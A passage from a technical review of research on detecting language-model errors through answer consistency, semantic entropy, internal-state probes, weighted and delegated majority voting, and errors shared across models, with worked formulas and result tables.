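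3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

In its simplest form, if a fraction $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times. If it answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, the entropy of its answers is 0.80. If it gives the same answer all ten times, the entropy is zero, even if that answer is Sydney, which is wrong.

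Tan and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on SciQ (science questions) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). For each model and dataset, they measured how well a method separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from the same number of inconsistent errors. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the eight combinations.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
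|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones. A gap like this is largely guaranteed because Tan and colleagues grouped the errors by whether the samples agreed, which is what semantic entropy measures. Scores on self-consistent errors can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary between samples and so look less certain than those errors. Neither score measures how semantic entropy performs on an ordinary mixture of errors.

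*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests semantic entropy without this selection on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy scored 0.58. It averaged 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Models often produce popular misconceptions with high confidence, so a measure of uncertainty misses many errors on these questions.

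The results for the other methods in Tan and colleagues' table are more informative, because the selection doesn't guarantee them in the same way. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict whether an answer is correct from the numbers inside the model as it processes the text. Probes detected self-consistent errors much better than chance, but not as well as inconsistent errors. So the model's internal states contain some information about these errors that its repeated answers don't.

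### Larger models and the cross-model probe

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As a result, self-consistent errors, which resampling can't expose, made up a larger share of the bigger models' errors. Higher agreement after switching to a larger model doesn't necessarily mean that the remaining errors will be easier to catch.

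Their remedy is to train a second probe on a different model. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and the probe uses its internal states to estimate whether the answer is wrong. The final error score is

$$s=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{second}},$$

where $s_{\text{own}}$ and $s_{\text{second}}$ are the two probes' scores and $\lambda$ is the weight on the second, chosen with a separate set of labelled answers. The idea is that two models seldom repeat the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

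The cross-model probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in all eight combinations, but some of the gain may come from using a stronger model. On SciQ errors by Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.879, but Llama's probe alone scored 0.874. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best value of $\lambda$ was 1, so the original probe contributed nothing. A second model with only 3 billion parameters still raised the score to between 0.836 and 0.845, although its own probe was slightly worse than the original. This suggests that the two models carry some complementary information.

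The second model needs only one pass over the answer, which takes much less compute than drawing many more samples. But training the probes requires access to the second model's internal states and answers already marked right or wrong. Tan and colleagues tested only short factual questions. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compare the text that several small models produce, which doesn't require access to internal states. They found that when each model's own samples agreed, the models disagreed with each other more on wrong answers than on right ones.

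### Consistent models and medical mistakes

Consistency can also mislead people choosing a model. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured whether a model applies a concept the same way when it writes something and when it later evaluates what it wrote. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers its own question. In another, it gives an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid. These tests measure consistency across related prompts, which is closer to coherence than to the agreement rate.

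They ran twelve such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and adjusted the scores so that zero meant chance and one meant perfect consistency. They then compared the scores with results from MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of realistic medical cases with physician-confirmed model errors. For each medical concept, such as triage, they calculated how often each model reproduced the known mistakes.

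More consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes. A logistic regression across 440 combinations of model and concept, controlling for accuracy on a medical exam, gave a coefficient of 1.116 on consistency. An increase of 0.1 in the consistency score went with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. The association was statistically significant (p = 0.036) after accounting for correlation between results from the same model or on the same concept.

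The association holds only between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was no longer significant (p = 0.66). A model's consistency on triage, for example, doesn't predict whether it makes more mistakes on triage than on other concepts. The association therefore comes from comparing ten models, which may differ in many other ways. The medical exam is a limited control for those differences because accuracy on it averaged 90%, which leaves little room to distinguish the stronger models.

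The result also depends heavily on one of the twelve tests, and removing that test substantially weakened the association. In it, the model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then has to recognise that the explanation is incomplete. Mancoridis and Hitzig connect this test to triage cases where models gave broadly correct advice but left out safety warnings or the signs that a patient needs urgent care. However, a model scores well on the test by noticing that something is missing, so it isn't obvious why a high score should go with more omissions.

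A tendency to say "yes" is another possible explanation, since "yes" is the consistent answer in all four tests about explanations. A model that readily approves whatever it reads would look consistent on those tests and might also accept a flawed medical answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency, and that their data are observational. The results give a reason not to choose a medical model on consistency alone, but they don't show that making a model more consistent would cause it to make more mistakes.

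## Reasoning switched on and off: concentrated errors and weighted votes

Voting works when a model's wrong answers scatter, so it matters whether long reasoning scatters or concentrates them. Ding's main study couldn't test this because it included no reasoning models. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size, training data and later training.

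Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with a "thinking" mode that the user can switch on or off. Both modes use the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so a difference between them can't come from what the model learned. Bahuguna had tried the same comparison on a commercially hosted model, but the provider's system accepted the setting without applying it, a problem that running open weights avoids.

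Qwen3 still worked through problems with thinking off, writing about 1,400 tokens per problem, compared with 6,300 with it on. The experiment therefore compares short and long reasoning in a model trained to do both.

Althoubi tests eight models, counting each reasoning mode of Qwen3 as a separate model. Four are Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters and reasoning switched on or off. Two are Olmo-3-Think models, which always reason at length, and two are Gemma-3 models, which don't. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times at a temperature of 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples. MATH-500, AIME and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) contain mathematics problems with open-ended answers. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests, with four and ten options respectively.

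### The collision index

Althoubi measured how much a model's errors pile up with a *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the index is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose the correct answer is 18, and a model gives it in three of eight samples. If the five wrong answers are all 26, the index is (5 × 4)/(5 × 4) = 1, and 26 wins the vote by five to three. If three of them are 26 and the other two are 14 and 31, the index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3, and 18 ties with 26. If all five differ, the index is 0, and 18 wins with three votes. The model's accuracy is the same in each case. Unlike the agreement rate, the index ignores correct answers, so higher accuracy alone doesn't raise it.

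The table shows the index for the two sizes of Qwen3, averaged over the problems where the model made at least two errors. The value with thinking off comes first.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

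The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If the setting made no difference, the chance of ten rises would be about one in a thousand. That figure overstates the evidence, because the ten comparisons come from only two sets of weights, which answered the same problems. Errors on the multiple-choice tests were already concentrated with thinking off. On GPQA, the index would be about 0.33 if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

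Reasoning also made the model more accurate, so the averages for the two modes cover different problems. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B made at least two errors on 117 problems with thinking off and on only 25 with it on. Those 25 might be problems with an unusually tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had at least ten such problems, the minimum Althoubi had set in advance, by a median of 0.124. The tenth comparison had only seven. Only three of the nine rises have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, so the conclusion depends on all nine being in the same direction.

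Althoubi also points out that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers, from 522 to 339 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes more mistakes will usually produce more distinct answers even if its mistakes are no more scattered. On AIME, for example, Qwen3-8B was wrong in 81% of samples with thinking off and 28% with it on.

A preference for certain option positions, which Ding found in the gpt-4.1 family, could also explain the multiple-choice results. Althoubi rules this out because both modes share the same weights and prompt. But position bias could be stronger in one mode than in the other, and Althoubi didn't shuffle the options to check. Position bias can't explain the rise on open-ended mathematics, because those problems have no options.

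More reasoning doesn't always concentrate answers further. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues, who forced reasoning models to continue past their normal stopping point. The models' answers became more varied and less accurate.

### Why voting loses so little

Voting removed at least as large a share of errors from the reasoning models as from the others, although it should help them less if reasoning concentrates errors. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote of eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the other four, but the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct. On average, voting removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 94.8% to 96.4% with thinking on and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off, which removed 31% and 32% of its errors. On the other four benchmarks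 combined, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'.

Althoubi explains this as two effects that roughly cancel out. Reasoning makes errors more damaging on problems where fewer than half the samples are correct, but it also makes those problems less common. On other problems, the correct answer nearly always wins the vote, however the wrong answers are distributed. With thinking off, Qwen3 had fewer than half its samples correct on an average of 36.9% of problems. With thinking on, the share was 13.6%, or 2.7 times smaller. It fell in all ten comparisons, by factors ranging from 1.4 (GPQA, 8B) to 6.5 (AMC, 32B).

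The 2.7 figure includes problems on which all eight samples were wrong, which no vote can fix. When Althoubi left these out, the vote found the correct answer on 6.7% of the remaining problems for Qwen3-8B with thinking on and 13.0% with it off. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Concentrated errors would produce this pattern, but few problems remained, and the difference between the four reasoning models and the other four was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

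Reasoning also made agreement a slightly worse confidence score. Turning thinking on lowered the AUROC of agreement for Qwen3-8B from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks combined. The pattern was the same for the 32B model. However, AUROC was higher with thinking on for some individual benchmarks, and it was no worse for the reasoning models as a group than for the other models.

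Lucky guesses put a limit on such scores in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If its accuracy is $a$ and the chance of a lucky guess is $c$, then $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$. A confidence score could at best rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

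$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}.$$

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its usable GPQA answers right. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew the answer to only 18% of the questions, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Under that assumption, the AUROC of its agreement could be at most 0.735. The actual AUROC was 0.605, which looks less poor against that ceiling than against 1. In Ding's study, gpt-4.1's vote was right 48% of the time on four-option questions, which gives a ceiling of about 0.82 by the same formula. Its AUROC was 0.61, so lucky guesses explain only part of the shortfall from 1.

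### Using confidence as a weight

A plain vote gives every sample the same weight. A weighted vote adds up a confidence score $c_i$ for each sample $i$ that gives an answer $a$, and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}c_i.$$

If three samples answer 26 with confidence 0.5 each and two answer 18 with confidence 0.8 each, 18 wins by 1.6 to 1.5. If the confidence for 26 rises to 0.6, 26 wins by 1.8 to 1.6. Two samples can outvote three only if their average confidence is more than 1.5 times as high, and they can outvote six only if it is more than three times as high.

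Some researchers compute these scores from the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens as it wrote. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. It can score a response by its least confident stretches or by its final tokens. Other researchers ask the model to rate its own answer, either in words or through P(True). *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, by Taubenfeld and colleagues, introduced confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), which uses such ratings as voting weights. Researchers can also have the model redo part of its work and score the answer by whether the model reaches it again.

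Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) write in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* that earlier studies reported higher accuracy from these weighting methods, including CISC and DeepConf, than from the plain vote. CISC gained most when it used P(True) as the confidence measure for weighting votes. In the 2022 voting experiments, by contrast, weighting by token probability was no better than counting votes.

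### 280 comparisons with the plain vote

Althoubi compared the plain vote with seven kinds of weighted vote. Six used one signal each: the output of a probe on the model's internal states, the entropy of its token probabilities, the probability of its answer, the length of the response, agreement, and the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh combined all six signals, with weights fitted on MATH-500. Seven methods, eight models and five benchmarks make 280 combinations.

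With 280 tests, about 14 would fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. Althoubi therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, under which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/280, or about 0.00018, to count as significant. The smallest was 0.016, so no result was significant. Even without the correction, only five combinations had p-values below 0.05.

Weighting rarely changed the outcome, as the weighted and plain votes tied on 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. The weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the remaining 1,010 or so. If the plain vote was right in the rest of these, weighting gained about 128 correct decisions overall, or 0.2 percentage points.

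This is good evidence that these weights make little difference, but not that they make none. On average, the two votes differed on fewer than four problems per combination. To pass the corrected threshold, a weighted vote would have had to differ on at least 13 problems and be right on every one. If weighting really wins 56.3% of the cases where the votes differ, showing this for a single method with 80% statistical power would take about 500 such cases. The votes differed on only 1.5% of questions in Althoubi's study, so finding that many cases would take more than 30,000 questions, and the largest benchmark in the study had 500. Althoubi acknowledges that the tests are conservative for this reason.

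Also, 40 of the 280 combinations could not have beaten an unweighted majority vote, because they always choose the same answer it does. Some weight each sample by how many samples share its answer, which squares the vote counts and doesn't change which answer has the most. The others give every sample on a problem the same agreement score, which doesn't change the winner either.

Althoubi didn't test CISC or DeepConf as published, or any method that discards low-confidence samples before the vote. Several simple signals added almost nothing to a vote over eight samples, but a better signal or more samples might add more.

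### Signals that rank answers well but don't change the vote

Some signals that failed as vote weights still separated right answers from wrong ones well. For one model on AMC, response length had an AUROC of 0.965, with longer responses more often wrong. But an AUROC calculated over a whole benchmark can be high just because a signal separates easy problems from hard ones. That doesn't help a vote, which only compares samples on the same problem.

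Suppose a model answers an easy problem correctly in all eight samples, each with a confidence of 0.9. On a hard problem, it gives the correct answer three times and the same wrong answer five times, each with a confidence of 0.5. Pooling the sixteen samples gives an AUROC of 0.86. But all the samples on the hard problem have equal weight, so the wrong answer still wins five to three. A person could use the confidence scores to decide which answer to check, but the scores can't correct the vote.

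Taubenfeld and colleagues made the same distinction in their work on CISC. They found that the gain from a weighted vote depended on how well the confidence measure separated right from wrong answers to the same question, and that no other property they tested predicted it. Calibration predicted the gain poorly, since the best-calibrated measure gave the smallest improvement and P(True), which gave the largest, was only moderately calibrated.

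Iwase and colleagues measured this ability for five open-weight reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. They calculated the AUROC within each problem that had both right and wrong samples, then averaged across problems. Across the twenty combinations of model and benchmark, the average AUROC ranged from 0.35 to 0.76 for the score DeepConf takes from the end of a response, and from 0.44 to 0.72 for P(True). For Ministral3-14B, the DeepConf score's AUROC was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, which means the model's more confident samples were more often wrong, and weighting votes by that score would favour its errors.

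Althoubi found a similar reversal within a single model, Qwen3-8B. A high probability for the answer tokens raised an answer's combined score with thinking off and lowered it with thinking on. One possible reason is that a long chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before it writes one, so the probability reflects the strength of that commitment. The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because it describes what the probability contributes after accounting for the other five signals, including agreement. It also didn't appear in the 32B model, where the contribution was negative in both modes.

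Combining the signals didn't help either. On the four benchmarks Althoubi hadn't used to fit the weights, the combined score's AUROC averaged 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone.

### Regenerating the end of the reasoning

Three methods published between April and June 2026 offer ways to make voting more effective. Althoubi did not test any of them in the paper published that September.

Iwase and colleagues proposed *prefix consistency* in May. They cut each response off after 75% of its tokens, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. An answer that appears both times gets a weight of 1 in the vote. If the two answers differ, each gets a smaller weight, 1/8 in the version that favours repeated answers most. Because regenerated answers also count, the method can return an answer that none of the original samples gave.

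The method relies on correct answers surviving regeneration more often than wrong ones. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0% of its correct answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. If $r_C$ and $r_W$ are these two rates and a question has only two possible answers, then with enough samples the weighted vote is right whenever a single sample is right with a probability above

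$$\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}.$$

The threshold is about 25% with the rates for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 50% for a plain vote. Nemotron2-9B repeated 45.0% of its correct answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones, which gives a threshold of 45%. Regeneration would therefore correct far fewer votes for that model.

The two rates can differ without the weighted vote helping, because the model tends to repeat any answer it gives often. Suppose the cut-off response had no influence on what followed, so that regenerating was the same as drawing a new sample. If there were two possible answers and the model was right, say, 40% of the time, it would repeat a correct answer 40% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. The formula would then give a threshold of 60%, so the weighted vote would fail just as the plain vote does. The method helps only if correct reasoning makes the model repeat its answer sufficiently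 more often than a new sample would. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B suggest that it does, since the model was right in only about 34% of single samples on those science problems but repeated 66% of its correct answers.

Prefix consistency had the highest within-problem AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations, usually around 0.7. It almost matched the accuracy of a large plain vote while using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer, counting the regenerated ones. It did worse than the plain vote for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where a single sample was right 90% of the time and the plain vote reached 97%.

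Iwase and colleagues generated 128 responses per problem for four of the models and 64 for the fifth, then drew from these pools repeatedly to simulate votes of different sizes. This measures how a model answers each problem much more precisely than Althoubi's eight samples do. But their error bars cover only the uncertainty from the repeated drawing, while Althoubi's confidence intervals also allow for the choice of problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by more than three percentage points. The savings in tokens are better supported than small differences in final accuracy.

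### Letting uncertain samples pass on their votes

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, had far more questions. They sampled Qwen3-1.7B 128 times on each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro and combined the answers using an idea from liquid democracy, in which voters can pass their votes to others:

1. Divide the 128 responses into 16 groups of eight. Each group backs its most common answer.
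2. Let each group keep a share of its vote for that answer. The share is larger when its eight answers agree.
3. Pass the rest to groups whose written reasoning is similar, as measured by comparing vectors that represent the text.
4. Repeat the passing until all the votes have settled on answers, then return the answer with the most.

On one philosophy question, ten groups gave the wrong answer and six gave the right one. The six used similar reasoning, while the ten reasoned in unrelated ways. More than half of the vote weight that the ten gave away therefore went to the six, and the right answer won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

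Sakai and colleagues derived a condition for such reversals. Suppose $k$ groups back answer A and a minority of $m$ groups backs B, with $n=k+m$. On average, a group backing A keeps a share $\alpha_A$ of its vote and sends a fraction $\lambda_A$ of the rest to B's supporters. Define $\alpha_B$ and $\lambda_B$ in the same way, and let $r=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for each side. If all the groups on a side behave alike, B wins when

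$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A-r_B\lambda_B)>k-m.$$

For the philosophy question, the left side of the condition is about 5.4 and the right side is 4, so the minority wins. The condition does not depend on which answer is correct. On an engineering question, the groups backing the wrong answer had more internal agreement, and delegation favoured that answer.

Delegation was right on 42.2% of all questions, and the majority of the 16 groups was right on 40.7%. On the 8,099 questions where fewer than 12 groups backed any one answer, delegation corrected 366 wrong majorities and overturned 185 correct ones, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴). This one comparison has 551 informative cases, while Althoubi's average combination has fewer than four.

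However, Sakai and colleagues counted every tied majority vote as wrong, so delegation could score higher just by breaking ties, which a coin toss would also do correctly some of the time. Their baseline also counts 16 group choices instead of all 128 answers, which ignores whether a group was unanimous or narrowly split and produces more ties. The p-value therefore doesn't show that delegation beats the usual majority vote. The evidence also comes from a single small model at the unusually high temperature of 1.5.

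P(True), the rating that worked best in CISC, was of little use for the model in this experiment. Its AUROC was 0.47 for individual ratings, slightly worse than chance. Averaging eight ratings raised it to 0.61, still below the 0.70 for agreement among a group's eight answers.

### Training a model to give better weights

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to make its confidence more informative. During training, the researchers stopped each response at several points and had the model answer immediately, several times over, to estimate how likely it was to get the problem right from there. A small probe estimated the same probability from the model's internal states.

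The model received a reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for the *confidence margin*. This margin is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the forced answers were correct, minus its average confidence at the other points. The probe's confidence then served as the voting weight. The table compares this method's average accuracy across the benchmarks with that of GRPO and RLCR. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a standard training method that here rewarded only correct answers. RLCR also rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately in words.

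| Training method | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence margin | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| GRPO | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| RLCR | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |

Weighting added 1.5 points after confidence-margin training and 0.4 points after GRPO, but subtracted 0.8 points after RLCR. The gain after confidence-margin training is larger than the 0.2 points in Althoubi's data, but small compared with the 10.6 points that the plain vote added to a single sample. The margin compares different points within one response. Training might do better if it compared different responses to the same problem, as a weighted vote does.

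Unlike the plain vote, the method also needs an answer key, because both the reward and the probe's training depend on checking the model's answers. Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, where such keys exist.

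## Polling models on questions that have no checker

People ask language models for forecasts, common-sense judgments and expert opinions that no program can check. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting finds the correct answers to such questions. They conclude that it doesn't, because models make the same mistakes, and that voting works in mathematics because a verifier can filter out wrong answers. The paper has better evidence for the shared mistakes than for the role of verifiers.

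### Five models and four sets of yes/no questions

They used five open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Every question had two possible answers, and the questions came from four sets:

- Com2Sense: 100 short scenarios that either make sense or don't.
- BoolQ: 100 factual questions.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 35 expert-level questions.
- Predict-the-Future: 100 questions about events that happened after the models' knowledge ended.

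Each model answered each question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0. Separate prompts asked for an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, and for a prediction of what percentage of language models would answer yes. The researchers also pooled the answers of all five models at a temperature of 1.0, which gave 125 votes per question. They compared five rules for choosing an answer:

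1. Majority vote.
2. Highest confidence, which returns the answer with the highest stated confidence.
3. Confidence-weighted vote.
4. Prediction-weighted vote, which counts each vote in proportion to its predicted popularity.
5. Surprisingly popular, which returns the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy designed the last rule for questions that most people get wrong (*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, 2017). One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is more famous than Harrisburg, the actual capital.

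Suppose 80 of 100 people vote yes and expect 95% of the group to do the same. The other 20 know that Harrisburg is the capital and vote no, but they know that most people don't, so they expect 80% to vote yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for no. Since yes actually gets 80% of the votes and no gets 20%, no is more popular than predicted, and the rule returns no, the correct answer.

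This works only if the minority is informed. If the 20 no voters were guessing, they might assume that most people agree with them and predict that 20% will vote yes. The average prediction would then be 80%, the same as the actual share, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular. If they predicted 10% instead, the average would be 78%, below the actual share, so the rule would return yes.

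On 490 questions put to people, with subjects ranging from state capitals to skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Prelec and colleagues also proved that votes and confidence alone can't always identify the right answer, even when respondents reason perfectly. They constructed two questions that had opposite correct answers but the same split of votes and the same confidence levels, so only the predictions distinguished them.

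Repeated samples from one model are a poor substitute for this kind of crowd. They all come from the same weights, so a sample that answers "no" doesn't come from a better-informed voter. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also collected votes and predictions with separate prompts, so no prediction can be matched to a particular vote. A crowd pooled from several models could contain an informed minority, but only if one or two of the models could answer correctly and the average prediction reflected the others' inability to do so.

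### What voting did to accuracy

The table gives accuracy in percent at a temperature of 1.0. The first figure is the average for a single sample, and the second is for a majority vote over one model's 25 samples.

| Model | BoolQ | Humanity's Last Exam | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | 27.3 → 28.7 | 52.6 → 53.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 10.1 → 11.7 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
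| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 11.7 → 8.7 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 28.2 → 25.1 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 21.4 → 20.2 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

Voting changed accuracy by more than four points in only one of these fifteen comparisons, a gain of 5.9 points for GPT-oss-20B on BoolQ. The other rules were no more reliable. For example, prediction weighting raised Gemma's accuracy on BoolQ from 61.1% to 69.9% but lowered GPT-oss-20B's from 74.0% to 66.9%. Pooling the five models didn't produce a consistent winner either. But with 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a vote is plus or minus seven to ten points, so the study could easily have missed gains of a few points.

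The Com2Sense results look wrong. Single samples from GPT-oss-20B were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of questions. Even if every sample was correct on the questions where the vote was right, at least 39% or so of samples must have been correct on the questions where the vote was wrong. Many of those votes would have been close, and the winner of a close vote often changes when the model answers again. Yet the winning answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases. GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3-32B show similar drops. A scoring error seems more likely than a real effect of this size, so these results are weak evidence that voting lowers accuracy.

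On the forecasting questions, every rule was about 50% accurate for every model, and all the confidence intervals include 50%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard this as their clearest negative test, because voting should help if it can extract hidden expertise. But the jury theorem predicts the same result for perfectly independent voters who are each right half the time. The models showed almost no ability to forecast these events, so voting couldn't be expected to help, whether or not their errors were correlated.

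### Why yes/no questions are a hard test

Yes/no questions make votes and predictions easy to compare, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable setting for polling. But a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong all give the same answer.

The main prompt also told the models to answer with just "YES" or "NO", so the newer experiment mostly tests whether repeating a short answer helps. The 2022 method relied on written reasoning, and voting with it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy by about six points on StrategyQA, which also consists of yes-or-no questions. The models and questions differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that voting can help on yes-or-no questions when the samples contain reasoning.

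### How often models make the same mistake

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also measured how wrong answers cluster in mathematics. They sampled 200 answers to each of 128 MATH problems and 128 AIME problems, then examined the problems where the most common answer was wrong. The table shows the range across models.

| Test | Problems where the most common answer was wrong | Share of wrong responses giving the most common wrong answer |
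|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.9–25.8% | 65–87% |
| AIME | 3.9–75.8% | 20–63% |

These shares overstate how concentrated errors usually are, because a wrong answer has to be fairly common to win the vote. Some also rest on very few problems, since 3.9% of 128 is five. More tellingly, when several models got a MATH question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Most MATH questions aren't multiple choice, so models would rarely agree on a wrong answer by chance.

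The researchers tested whether models agree even when they have no relevant knowledge by showing them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and having them choose A, B, C or D after each one. They measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as expected from how often each one picks each letter, and 1 when they always agree. Some pairs scored well above zero, and the highest kappa was 0.35. If two models use the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 means that they agree on 51% of strings instead of the 25% expected by chance.

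Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to shared inductive biases, meaning tendencies that come from how the models learn. The models may be reacting to the same features of each string. If every printable character is equally likely, about three-quarters of the strings contain at least one capital A, B, C or D, and two models that tend to copy such a letter would agree more often than chance. A shared preference for one letter can't explain the agreement, because kappa corrects for that. The experiment shows that models can agree without sharing any relevant facts, but it doesn't show how much of their agreement on real questions has the same cause.

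### More accurate models share more errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
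|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models with the same basic architecture on the HuggingFace leaderboard, where that information was available. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for these factors. According to the regression for Helm, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions both miss.

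The random baseline understates how often models would share wrong answers anyway, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct. A better model may rule out two implausible options and choose the plausible wrong one, so its errors will match those of other good models even if they work differently. This matters for explaining the correlation, but shared errors have the same effect on a vote whatever their cause.

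Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It compares how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

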